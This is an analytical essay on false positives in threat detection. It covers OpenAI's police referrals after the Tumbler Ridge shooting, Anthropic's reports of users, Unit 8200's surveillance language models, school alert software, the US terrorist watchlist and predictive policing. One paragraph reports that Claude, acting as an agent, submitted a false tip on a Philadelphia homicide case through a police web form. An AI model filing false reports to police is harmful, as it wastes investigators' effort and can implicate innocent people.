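It is harder to say whether they were wrong given what they knew. The attack was eight months away, and most people who write violent things to a chatbot never attack anyone. To take an invented figure, suppose that one in 1,000 accounts resembling this one belongs to a future attacker. A rule that referred Van Rootselaar would also send the police to 999 other people. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile if missing an attacker does more than 999 times as much harm as a needless police visit. That is easy to believe of a school shooting that a visit would have prevented. OpenAI may be able to estimate the real figure, but it has not published one.

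OpenAI has since loosened its standard. Reviewers now look for an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others and can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered that account today. The new standard should catch more dangerous people who give few details, but it also covers many more harmless people, because violent fantasies without a plan are weaker evidence than a named school and a date.

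According to O'Leary, work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. She did not mention any review of the accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. When an agency lowers a threshold, starting with its old decisions takes little effort, because someone has already found those cases worrying.

Van Rootselaar also kept using ChatGPT after the ban, through a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered hers only after her name became public. Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who read much of the chat history, told Vennavally-Rao that the accounts contained long violent fantasies about mass killings. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer. If they had, a reviewer who connected the two accounts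 would have had much stronger evidence than either one provided alone.

### How a ChatGPT conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the process in stages:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
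3. A small share of cases receives a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

This design avoids some of the errors in Omar's case, because the reviewers see the original words in context instead of a summary of a translation. Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral, and a user may first learn of one when the police arrive.

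The process also depends on how much time the reviewers have. OpenAI once described them as "a small team". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. OpenAI has not published the number of reviewers or flags, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers typically spend ten minutes on a flag or 57 seconds, as in the earlier example.

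OpenAI has also added milder responses. In late October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that repeated chats like this might lead it to temporarily pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a novelist's chat by mistake would annoy them but do little harm, so this step can be justified on much weaker evidence than a police referral requires.

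### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police and other authorities from July to September 2026. The company announced the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of users and conversations it had screened.

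This works out to a little over two referrals a day. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI refers at most about one user in a million each quarter. Referrals are therefore very rare, but most of them could still be wrong.

The referrals and the automated flags each have their own precision. There were just over 200 referrals, but we don't know how many of those users were real threats. For the automated flags, we know neither the total nor how many were correct. Suppose 100 of the 200 referrals were correct and reviewers dismissed no real threats. The precision of the referrals would be 50%. The precision of the flags would be 5% if reviewers had started with 2,000 flags, and 0.05% if they had started with 200,000. With 200,000 flags, the system would depend almost entirely on tired reviewers dismissing flags correctly.

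OpenAI publishes other measurements of how ChatGPT handles dangerous conversations. It reported that, on one model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others, and that the safety summaries ChatGPT uses for context scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Neither figure measures how often the company flags or reports a harmless user.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, containing what it considers "meaningful findings". The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

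### Two cases that OpenAI cites

OpenAI's announcement linked to news reports of two cases. In the first, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo is accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo took these details from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so some may have changed in the retelling.

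This case has not been confirmed as either a false positive or a real threat. The referral may have saved a child if the man meant what he wrote, but if he did not, he lost almost two months of his life over conversations with a chatbot, and possibly his relationship with his son.

The second case is a cyberstalking prosecution in Palm Beach County, Florida, probably the one described in 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. He wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the sheriff's office.

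Officers then went to check on the woman. She told them that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media, and she had saved screenshots of many of the messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, under a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison sentence. The plea does not prove that he would have killed her. Her screenshots supported OpenAI's referral, but they did not depend on OpenAI's judgement, so they could also have shown that the referral was mistaken.

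In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer reasonably objects to this. A message such as "then he waits until they are asleep" could be a plan or the next line of a story that the chatbot was helping to write. OpenAI's reviewers can read both sides of the conversation before they make a referral, but police who receive only one side cannot check whether the reviewers understood it. The company may have privacy or legal reasons for leaving out the replies, but including them would help police clear people who were writing fiction.

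Neither case is strong evidence for the July to September figure. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported the Brazilian man before July, and federal agents had the Florida messages by May. OpenAI also chose both examples and had no reason to pick its worst referrals.

### Lawsuits and other companies' referrals

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are suing OpenAI over its failure to make a referral to the authorities. Victims' families filed seven of the suits, and in early September 2026 another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, began suits in the same California court (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).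 OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province then sued OpenAI as well, for failing to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The 38 lawsuits over one missed referral give OpenAI a strong reason to refer more people, even if it wins them all. Futurism reported that when users objected to OpenAI reporting people to the police, Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, called the move an "entirely predictable course correction" after lawsuits and a press campaign against the company. Futurism also quoted a worry about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and need to keep their work confidential. Their ordinary work, like that of reporters who cover terrorism,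 resembles what the software looks for.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, its monitoring software flagged a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. She has been charged with making a written threat. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

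A diary entry is an odd kind of threat because its writer does not expect anyone to read it, but it can still record a real plan. As with Zachary Newell's threats against a preschool, a conviction might not establish whether she would have attacked anyone.

According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported a second user within six weeks, this time in San Francisco, for allegedly threatening the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, points out that Anthropic has not published its threshold for a referral. A company will also find it hard to be impartial when judging threats against its own chief executive, though it would be strange to expect it to ignore them.

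No public report appears to confirm that an AI company referred a harmless user to the police, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, because referrals become public mainly when prosecutors bring charges. If officers visit a user and conclude that the user was writing a thriller, neither the police nor the company has much reason to announce it, and the user may prefer to keep quiet. The known cases therefore make referrals look more accurate than they are.

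Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes a different kind of mistake. Claude itself submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a police website; nobody at Anthropic had referred a user. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Tip lines may receive more reports like this as AI agents fill in more forms, and each one adds a harmless item to the queue.

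### Unit 8200's language models

The main account of Unit 8200's work is *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine in March 2025. The magazine investigated jointly with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call, relying largely on anonymous Israeli security sources.

The unit was already using smaller language models to transcribe and translate spoken Arabic, and to classify and search the results. Two sources said these tools helped the army find Palestinians in the West Bank who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking". The army had also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids.

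Detecting anger is very different from detecting a planned attack. If a man says he hates the soldiers at a checkpoint, a model that labels him angry is correct. But if an officer takes that label as a sign that he is planning an attack, and he isn't, the man becomes a false positive. The same thing happened to the Al Jazeera reporter in the SKYNET slides, who did travel like a courier.

Commanders can read the translated material in Hebrew and choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. The sources said arrests have risen significantly and the lists of suspects in each town keep growing. One source said a division commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month" in his area.

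The sources considered the scale of these arrests a more pressing issue than the models' accuracy. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a commander makes a fixed number of arrests, then even with a perfect model

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\text{real attackers in the area}}{\text{arrests}}$$

Suppose 20 people in the area are planning attacks and the commander wants 100 arrests a month. A perfect model puts those 20 at the top of the list, but the other 80 arrests are still false positives. If nobody new starts planning an attack, all 100 arrests the following month are false positives. A better model cannot fix this, because the quota determines how far down the list the soldiers go.

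The army can also use administrative detention to imprison a Palestinian for six months without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose, and can then extend the term. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. A trial might reveal that a translation was wrong or that a phone belonged to someone else. Without a trial, the detainee cannot point out such mistakes and the army does not learn of them.

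The larger model was still in training in the second half of 2024. One source said the unit had given it 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* describes a collection of phone conversations and text messages. The army wanted a model that understood spoken dialects, because the available ones handled only formal Arabic, and expected it to answer questions about named individuals. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, recalled that his team had initially hoped AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be".

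That hope faces the same problems as American data mining did after 2001, a low base rate and a shortage of past attackers to learn from. Answering questions is a more realistic use, but it also has risks. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought an analyst using such a tool might detect threats that people miss, but might also draw false connections with serious consequences.

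A model trained on local speech should make fewer mistakes with dialect and slang. Unit 8200 also has a huge collection of harmless conversations, which outside researchers lack. One source said that a call in which someone just says he is waiting outside a school is "gold" for training. Such calls would be just as valuable for measuring the models' false positive rates, but the unit has not published any such measurements.

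The army did not answer the journalists' specific questions. Its spokesperson said that any use of technology follows "a rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure that intelligence is as accurate as possible. This does not address the complaint about the scale of arrests, since accurate intelligence about who is angry could still lead to the arrest of many people who planned nothing.

+972 Magazine did not establish whether the army had deployed the larger model, and no later public report appears to have done so. The evidence of harm in the West Bank therefore concerns the smaller models. It is also separate from the evidence about Lavender, a system for selecting people to bomb in Gaza.

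### School monitoring in the United States

The best public figures come from schools. The Associated Press obtained the record of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, where officials judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 incidents over ten months to be nonissues. They considered the other incidents, a little over 400, to be real, which is a precision of about 35%.

The precision depends heavily on which alerts count as real. An alert about self-harm, for example, can be correct without concerning any danger to other people. Officials credit the software with dozens of warnings of imminent suicide or violence. If that meant 36 of the 1,200 alerts, the precision for imminent danger would be 3%, compared with the first figure of 35% for the same alerts. The officials' count may cover more than ten months, which would make the precision even lower.

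Polk County, Florida, had nearly 500 alerts over four years, or about ten a month, compared with about 120 a month in Lawrence. The districts may have used different settings or counted different things, so a third district could not use either rate to predict its own workload. The 72 involuntary hospitalisations that followed the Polk alerts reflect how often adults took an alert seriously. They don't measure precision, because the adults may have been wrong.

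The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how people respond to it, as the girl's arrest in Tennessee showed. A district that cannot improve the software can still have a teacher talk to the student first, where the law allows it.

The claim that the software saves lives should be taken seriously, since it can alert staff to a student's suicide note in time for them to find the student. But staff cannot know whether the student would have died without the alert, because a friend or parent might also have noticed. They also don't see the students who stopped writing about their feelings on school accounts. A better test would be to introduce the software in some schools earlier than in others and compare suicide attempts and hospital admissions. These events are rare, so the study would need a large number of schools.

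### What would be needed to calculate precision

The three settings disclose very different amounts. The table leaves out Anthropic, which has published no comparable figures.

| | OpenAI | Unit 8200 | Lawrence schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages screened | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Flags | Not public | Not public | More than 1,200 in ten months |
| Cases passed on for action | More than 200 referrals in three months | Not public | Not public |
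| Flags or actions judged wrong | Not public | Not public | Almost two-thirds of flags |
| Missed threats | One known failure to refer | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI could calculate the precision of its referrals without revealing anything about its detection software, but the agencies that received the 200 referrals would have to tell the company what they found. A useful reply would distinguish evidence from outside the chat, such as a weapon or threatening messages to the victim, from an arrest based on the chat alone, because such an arrest wouldn't independently confirm the company's judgement.

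Some agencies won't reply, and some cases will stay unclear, but partial answers still narrow the range of possible precision. Suppose the police resolve 120 of 200 referrals and find that 60 of those were real threats. The precision is then between 30% (60 of 200), if none of the other 80 were real, and 70% (140 of 200), if all of them were.

Automated systems produce too many flags to investigate every one, so a company would need to investigate a random sample. If about half the flags were correct, a sample of 400 would measure that share to within about five percentage points. If only 1% were correct, the same sample would contain about four real threats, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 and narrow the estimate to between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. The sample also has to include flags that reviewers dismissed, or the company can't measure how often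 they dismiss a real threat.

Missed threats are harder to count because a random sample of unflagged messages would contain almost none. The practical method is to start from known attackers and look for their accounts, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. This finds only people who went on to attack and who used the service under a traceable name.

For OpenAI's referrals from July to September 2026, the public has the outcome of none. The precision could be anything from 0% to 100%.

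## What do watchlists and predictive policing show about false positives?

Language models have screened messages for only a few years, and the organisations that use them publish very little about the models' mistakes. The US terrorist watchlist and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, are much older, and auditors, judges and researchers have followed some of their errors from beginning to end. Both flag people or places as dangerous and pass the flags to officers who act on them, though neither depends on a language model.

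### How people get onto the US terrorist watchlist

On 11 September 2001, the US aviation authority's no-fly list had 12 people on it, and the authority did not know that the State Department kept its own list of suspected terrorists. The government had at least a dozen separate lists, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 2003, the government set up the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center to merge them.

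Embassies, intelligence agencies and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the merged list. According to *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the nominating agency needs a "reasonable suspicion" that the person is or has been involved in terrorism, based on specific facts and rational inferences from them. A hunch is not enough, and neither is a person's race, religion or lawful speech on its own.

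This standard does not require the suspicion to be more likely true than false, as the American Civil Liberties Union has long complained. Suppose agencies nominate 1,000 people who each have a 20% chance of being involved in terrorism. About 800 of those entries will be false positives, even if the agencies apply the standard correctly every time. A person can stay on the list even after a court acquits them of terrorism. Some entries, called exception records, do not have to meet the standard. They cover people such as relatives and associates of suspects, and the government uses them mainly to decide who may enter the country.

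The list grew from about 150,000 records in April 2004 to 1.8 million in November 2022, though one person can have several records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, counted more than a million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

Part of the watchlist's growth followed a single false negative. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. The government had enough information to put him on the list but had not done so. The Terrorist Screening Center then changed its procedures, and agencies nominated more people. No single false positive has led to a comparable reduction in the list.

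### What the auditors found

In 2007, auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found inaccurate or inconsistent information in more than a third of the terrorist watchlist records they examined, The Washington Times (2007) reported. They also found more than 6,000 duplicates and no effective process for correcting errors, while the list was growing by 20,000 names a month. The Terrorist Screening Center, which maintained the list, accepted all 18 recommendations, according to the inspector general's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007). The center had also set up an office for complaints from people who said they were listed by mistake.

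The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) examined the people the FBI had nominated to the watchlist. Its main results came from 216 terrorism cases between 2006 and the first half of 2008.

| Failure by the FBI | How often |
|---|---|
| Did not nominate the subject of a terrorism investigation | 15% |
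| Did not update a record that needed it | 67% |
| Did not remove someone after closing the case | 8% |
| Did not remove someone on time | 72% |

In one case, the FBI kept a person on the list five years too long, according to Courthouse News (2009). Senator Patrick Leahy, who cited the 72% figure, worried about people who could not get off the list. Senator Charles Grassley worried that bad record keeping could let terrorists into the country, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The audit supports both concerns, since the FBI was leaving suspects off the list while keeping cleared people on it. Bad records can give an agency too many false positives and too many false negatives at the same time.

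The auditors also reviewed 68,669 identities on the list and questioned 35% of them, or about 24,000. Courthouse News said these entries were based on outdated information, while Newsday said they involved cases the FBI had not classified as terrorism. The 35% is not a false positive rate under either description, because the auditors compared the list with the FBI's own files and did not try to establish who was a terrorist. The accuracy of a person's record does not show whether that person is dangerous.

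By 2014, the auditors found no terrorism suspects whom the FBI had failed to nominate for the watchlist. But the FBI still took about 78 days to remove people it no longer considered a threat, a delay the auditors blamed on "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters, Courthouse News reported. The FBI had fixed the errors that might lead to an attack sooner than the ones that only harmed the people on the list.

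In January 2026, the Republican majority on the same Senate committee published FBI documents about Christine Crowder, a Catholic school teacher in Texas who is married to a senior federal air marshal. The FBI had put her on a watchlist after an unverified anonymous tip connected with 6 January 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI put Catholic school teacher on terrorist watch list after unverified tip* (2026). The Examiner says the FBI surveilled her for more than two years, while The Daily Signal's *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (2026) says nearly two. The senators who released the documents are critics of the administration that listed her, and their account does not show how many other unverified tips led to watchlisting.

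### Getting off the list

Airport staff can also stop someone who is not on the list but has a similar name. They have stopped Senator Ted Kennedy, Representative John Lewis and several babies for this reason. Names in Arabic and many other languages have no single English spelling, so one suspect's record may contain many variants, and each can match more innocent travellers. Shared surnames can also cause false matches, since most Sikh men have the same last name and most Sikh women share another.

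A traveller who keeps being searched can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, which receives 16,000 to 18,000 requests a year. In its standard reply, the department says that it can "neither confirm nor deny" whether the traveller is on a watchlist, and that it has made any corrections it considered necessary. It may also give the traveller a number to enter when booking flights, which helps airlines avoid mistaking them for somebody else.

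The department told the Senate committee that 98% of applicants are not on the watchlist. Some share a name with someone who is, and others were screened for other reasons. Americans can face extra screening for at least 22 reasons, including random selection. The secrecy therefore also hurts people who are not on the list. In *Jibril v. Mayorkas*, a family sued over searches that they blamed on the watchlist. A judge dismissed the case after the government said, in a statement the family could not see, that the family was not on it.

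The committee also reports that 710 US citizens and permanent residents applied between the 2018 and 2022 fiscal years, and that the government removed 99 of them, about one in seven, from the watchlist, including five from the No Fly List. Since the programme would have received about 85,000 requests in those five years, the 710 are presumably the Americans who turned out to be on the list. Those who stayed on it may be dangerous, or they may be harmless people about whom the government still has a reasonable suspicion.

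### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. In November 2004, an FBI agent who was investigating her filled in a form to nominate her to some watchlists. He did not intend to put her on the No Fly List. But the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, and he ticked the ones on which he wanted her to appear. She was put on the No Fly List because he left its box blank.

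On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her she was no longer on the No Fly List, and she flew out the next day.

Despite that correction, the State Department revoked her student visa at the end of the month, and she found out when she tried to return to Stanford in March. She applied for redress. About a year later, the Transportation Security Administration sent a form letter saying that it had modified her records if it had decided they needed correcting. The letter did not say whether the agency had changed them.

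Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government fought the case for eight years. The agent learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. She could not attend the trial that December because she had no visa. In January 2014, Judge William Alsup ruled that the government had violated her right to due process. By then, the government had admitted that she was no threat to national security and that it had put her on the No Fly List by mistake.

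Alsup found it suspicious that things had kept going wrong for Ibrahim after the government said it had corrected the mistake. A wrong entry can spread through many connected databases, and he compared it to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to search every watchlist and database for traces of the error. That is a big job because the list is shared so widely. In 2019, the FBI was sharing part of it with more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies and about 533 private organisations, such as the security forces of hospitals and colleges.

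Neither a higher standard of suspicion nor a more accurate classifier would have helped Ibrahim, because the agent never thought she met the standard for the No Fly List. Each later stage accepted what it received, as in the invented case of Omar's phone call. Anyone who compared the form with the agent's intention could easily have seen the mistake, but only the agent knew what he had intended, and nobody outside the government had the form. Ibrahim had the strongest reason to compare them, but she needed eight years of litigation to do it.

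### FBI v. Fikre

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned that he was on the No Fly List when FBI agents questioned him in Sudan in 2010. He says they offered to take him off the list if he became an informant about his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused, and sued. In 2016, during the case, the government removed him from the list without explaining why it had put him on it. It then asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that he had got what he wanted.

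In March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Fikre's lawsuit to continue. An official had declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the list "based on the currently available information". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the declaration did not settle whether the government might list Fikre again for doing the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

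An agency that withdraws a flag without giving a reason may help the person who complained, but the rule or habit that produced the flag can produce it again. The agency also learns nothing about its false positives, since an unexplained removal could mean that the evidence was wrong, that the threat had passed, or that the agency wanted to end a lawsuit.

### The government's case for a low standard and for secrecy

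The case for a low standard is that being listed often has mild consequences. Under the cost rule, even a small chance that a traveller has a bomb justifies searching a bag. The 2009 bombing attempt shows what can happen when officials have suspicious information but do not act on it. The committee also notes that no terrorist has brought down a US aircraft since the government expanded its screening. The list may have helped, but the government also introduced explosive detectors, body scanners and other checks over the same period.

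A low standard for listing people is harder to defend when one watchlist serves many purposes. Border officers, police, visa officials and military bases all use parts of it. The No Fly List is a smaller subset, and courts have recognised that people on it can lose a job, medical care or years with their family. A threshold that is right for a bag search is far too low for a flight ban. A flag also achieves little if the response to it is too weak. Airport screening picked out some of the September 11 hijackers on the day, but it required extra screening only of their checked bags.

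The Department of Homeland Security argues that telling people whether they are on the list would help terrorists evade security and could expose investigations. This is plausible, because a terrorist group could have its members ask and then send the ones who were not on the list. But the argument is weakest for people whom an airline has already refused to carry. They have a good idea of why, so the government reveals little by confirming it.

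The law now roughly follows this distinction. In 2014, a federal judge in Oregon called the redress process for the No Fly List "wholly ineffective" in a case brought by 13 US citizens. Since 2015, the government has told Americans and permanent residents whether they are on the list and given some of the reasons. A federal appeals court upheld this process in 2019. People who can fly but are repeatedly searched are still not told whether they are on a watchlist, and appeals courts have mostly accepted that.

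### Predictions in Plainfield and Chicago

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that gave police small areas to patrol on each shift and the types of crime to expect there. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, an investigation for the news site The Markup, Sankin and Mattu (2023) checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a precision below 0.5%.

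Crime on one block during one shift is rare, so even useful software would have low precision. This is a better defense of Geolitica than the usual one, that patrols may have deterred the predicted crimes and made correct predictions look like false positives. Deterrence does not explain the misses well in Plainfield, where a police captain told the reporters that officers had rarely used the predictions, if at all. To judge Geolitica fairly, one would also need to know how often a local officer's guesses, or random ones, would have been right.

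In 2013, a pilot version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List named 426 residents whom the police considered most likely to be involved in a homicide, as killers or victims, partly because they had been arrested alongside people who were later killed. In *Predictions Put into Practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) of the RAND Corporation found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the list, and the researchers suspected that some had used it to look for suspects after shootings.

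Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over a year, three were on the list. Three deaths among 426 people is a rate about 47 times the average for a city of 2.7 million, so the list did identify people at unusual risk. It also missed more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed. Those false positives would have done very little harm if the police had sent social workers. They did much more harm when the police used the list to find suspects, and someone listed as a possible victim could become a suspect because of the same entry. The city dropped the programme in 2019.

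### Feedback loops

A feedback loop occurs when a system's predictions influence the data it later learns from. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South because they used to patrol North more. The police have ten patrols, and each finds five offences a month in either district.

If the software divides the patrols according to past records, six go to North and four to South. They find 30 new offences in North and 20 in South, so 60% of the new offences are in North, as the software predicted. The original imbalance persists, and anyone who checks the forecast against the new records will think it was perfect.

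If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the imbalance grows.

| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one month | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After two months | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After three months | 210 | 40 | 84% |

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find additional offences wherever they went, the algorithm assigned the same neighbourhoods an even higher likelihood of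 crime.

PredPol's defenders fairly objected that the company did not use drug offences. It used crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that reports from the public weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it as long as offences found by patrols also go into the data.

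They also proposed a correction, which gives less weight to offences from places where the police were more likely to be looking. In the example with six patrols in North and four in South, dividing the new offences by the number of patrols gives 5 for both North (30/6) and South (20/4). This cannot work if all ten patrols go to North, because South then produces no data to correct, so the police have to keep some patrols in places where the software does not predict crime.

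### The surveillance ceiling

Pollanen's paper on the likelihood ratio wall describes a related problem that retraining on better-weighted data does not solve. Many of the scores that courts use count markers such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, and flag anyone with enough of them. Harmless people in heavily policed areas collect more of these markers than harmless people elsewhere. Pollanen shows that such a score therefore has a lower maximum precision for people in those areas, even if real offenders are equally common elsewhere. He calls this limit the surveillance ceiling.

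Suppose a harmless person has a 15% chance of having each marker in the lightly policed group A and a 35% chance in the heavily policed group B, and that the markers are independent. With five markers and a threshold of three, the score flags 2.7% of harmless people in group A and 24% in group B, or about 9 times as many. With ten markers and a threshold of six, it flags 0.14% and 9.5%, or about 69 times as many. Adding markers of the same kind and raising the threshold flags fewer harmless people in both groups, but increases the ratio between the two rates.

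Pollanen proves that the ratio grows exponentially. Let $k$ be the number of markers, $\theta$ the share of them that triggers a flag, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the probabilities for harmless people, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the false positive rates. If $\theta > p_B > p_A$, then as $k$ increases

$$\frac{1}{k}\log\frac{q_B}{q_A} \to D(\theta\,\|\,p_A) - D(\theta\,\|\,p_B) > 0$$

where $D(\theta\,\|\,p)$ is a standard measure of how far $\theta$ is from $p$. Harmless people in group B start closer to the threshold, so more of them cross it by chance.

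Real markers tend to occur together, since an arrest often leads to a missed court date. Pollanen therefore also calculated an example with ten correlated markers and a base rate of 3%.

| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people with a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
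| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The same score, with the same threshold, is mostly right about one group and mostly wrong about the other.

The most doubtful assumption is that offenders have the same number of markers in both groups. Heavier policing should produce more records about offenders too, so the score would flag more of them. Pollanen tested this by raising sensitivity in the heavily policed group to about 72%, and the gap in precision shrank only from sixfold to fivefold. The gap could shrink further if policing affected offenders' records more strongly than he assumed.

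Real data fit the theory but do not prove it. Pollanen studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. The groups may have differed in other ways, and reoffending was measured by arrests, so heavier policing also affects who counts as a false positive.

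### Trials that found benefits, and current use

The best result for predictive policing comes from *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by Mohler and colleagues, several of whom had a financial interest in PredPol. In Los Angeles, officers received either the algorithm's map or one drawn by a police analyst, chosen at random each day. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by 7.4% on average. Patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. In a later comparison, some of the same researchers found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made bias worse, but both methods could still have inherited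 it.

Other trials were less encouraging. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime. In Philadelphia, patrols by marked cars in the predicted areas were associated with 31% less property crime, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the result was not statistically significant. Rare events are difficult to predict, and their rarity also makes it difficult to tell whether a programme works.

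All of this is consistent with the low precision in Plainfield. A patrol car that spends 20 minutes on a quiet street harms almost nobody, so a forecast that is wrong more than 99% of the time can still be worth following if it is better than the alternative. The case for predicting places is much stronger than the case for lists of people, because each false positive on those lists is an identifiable person.

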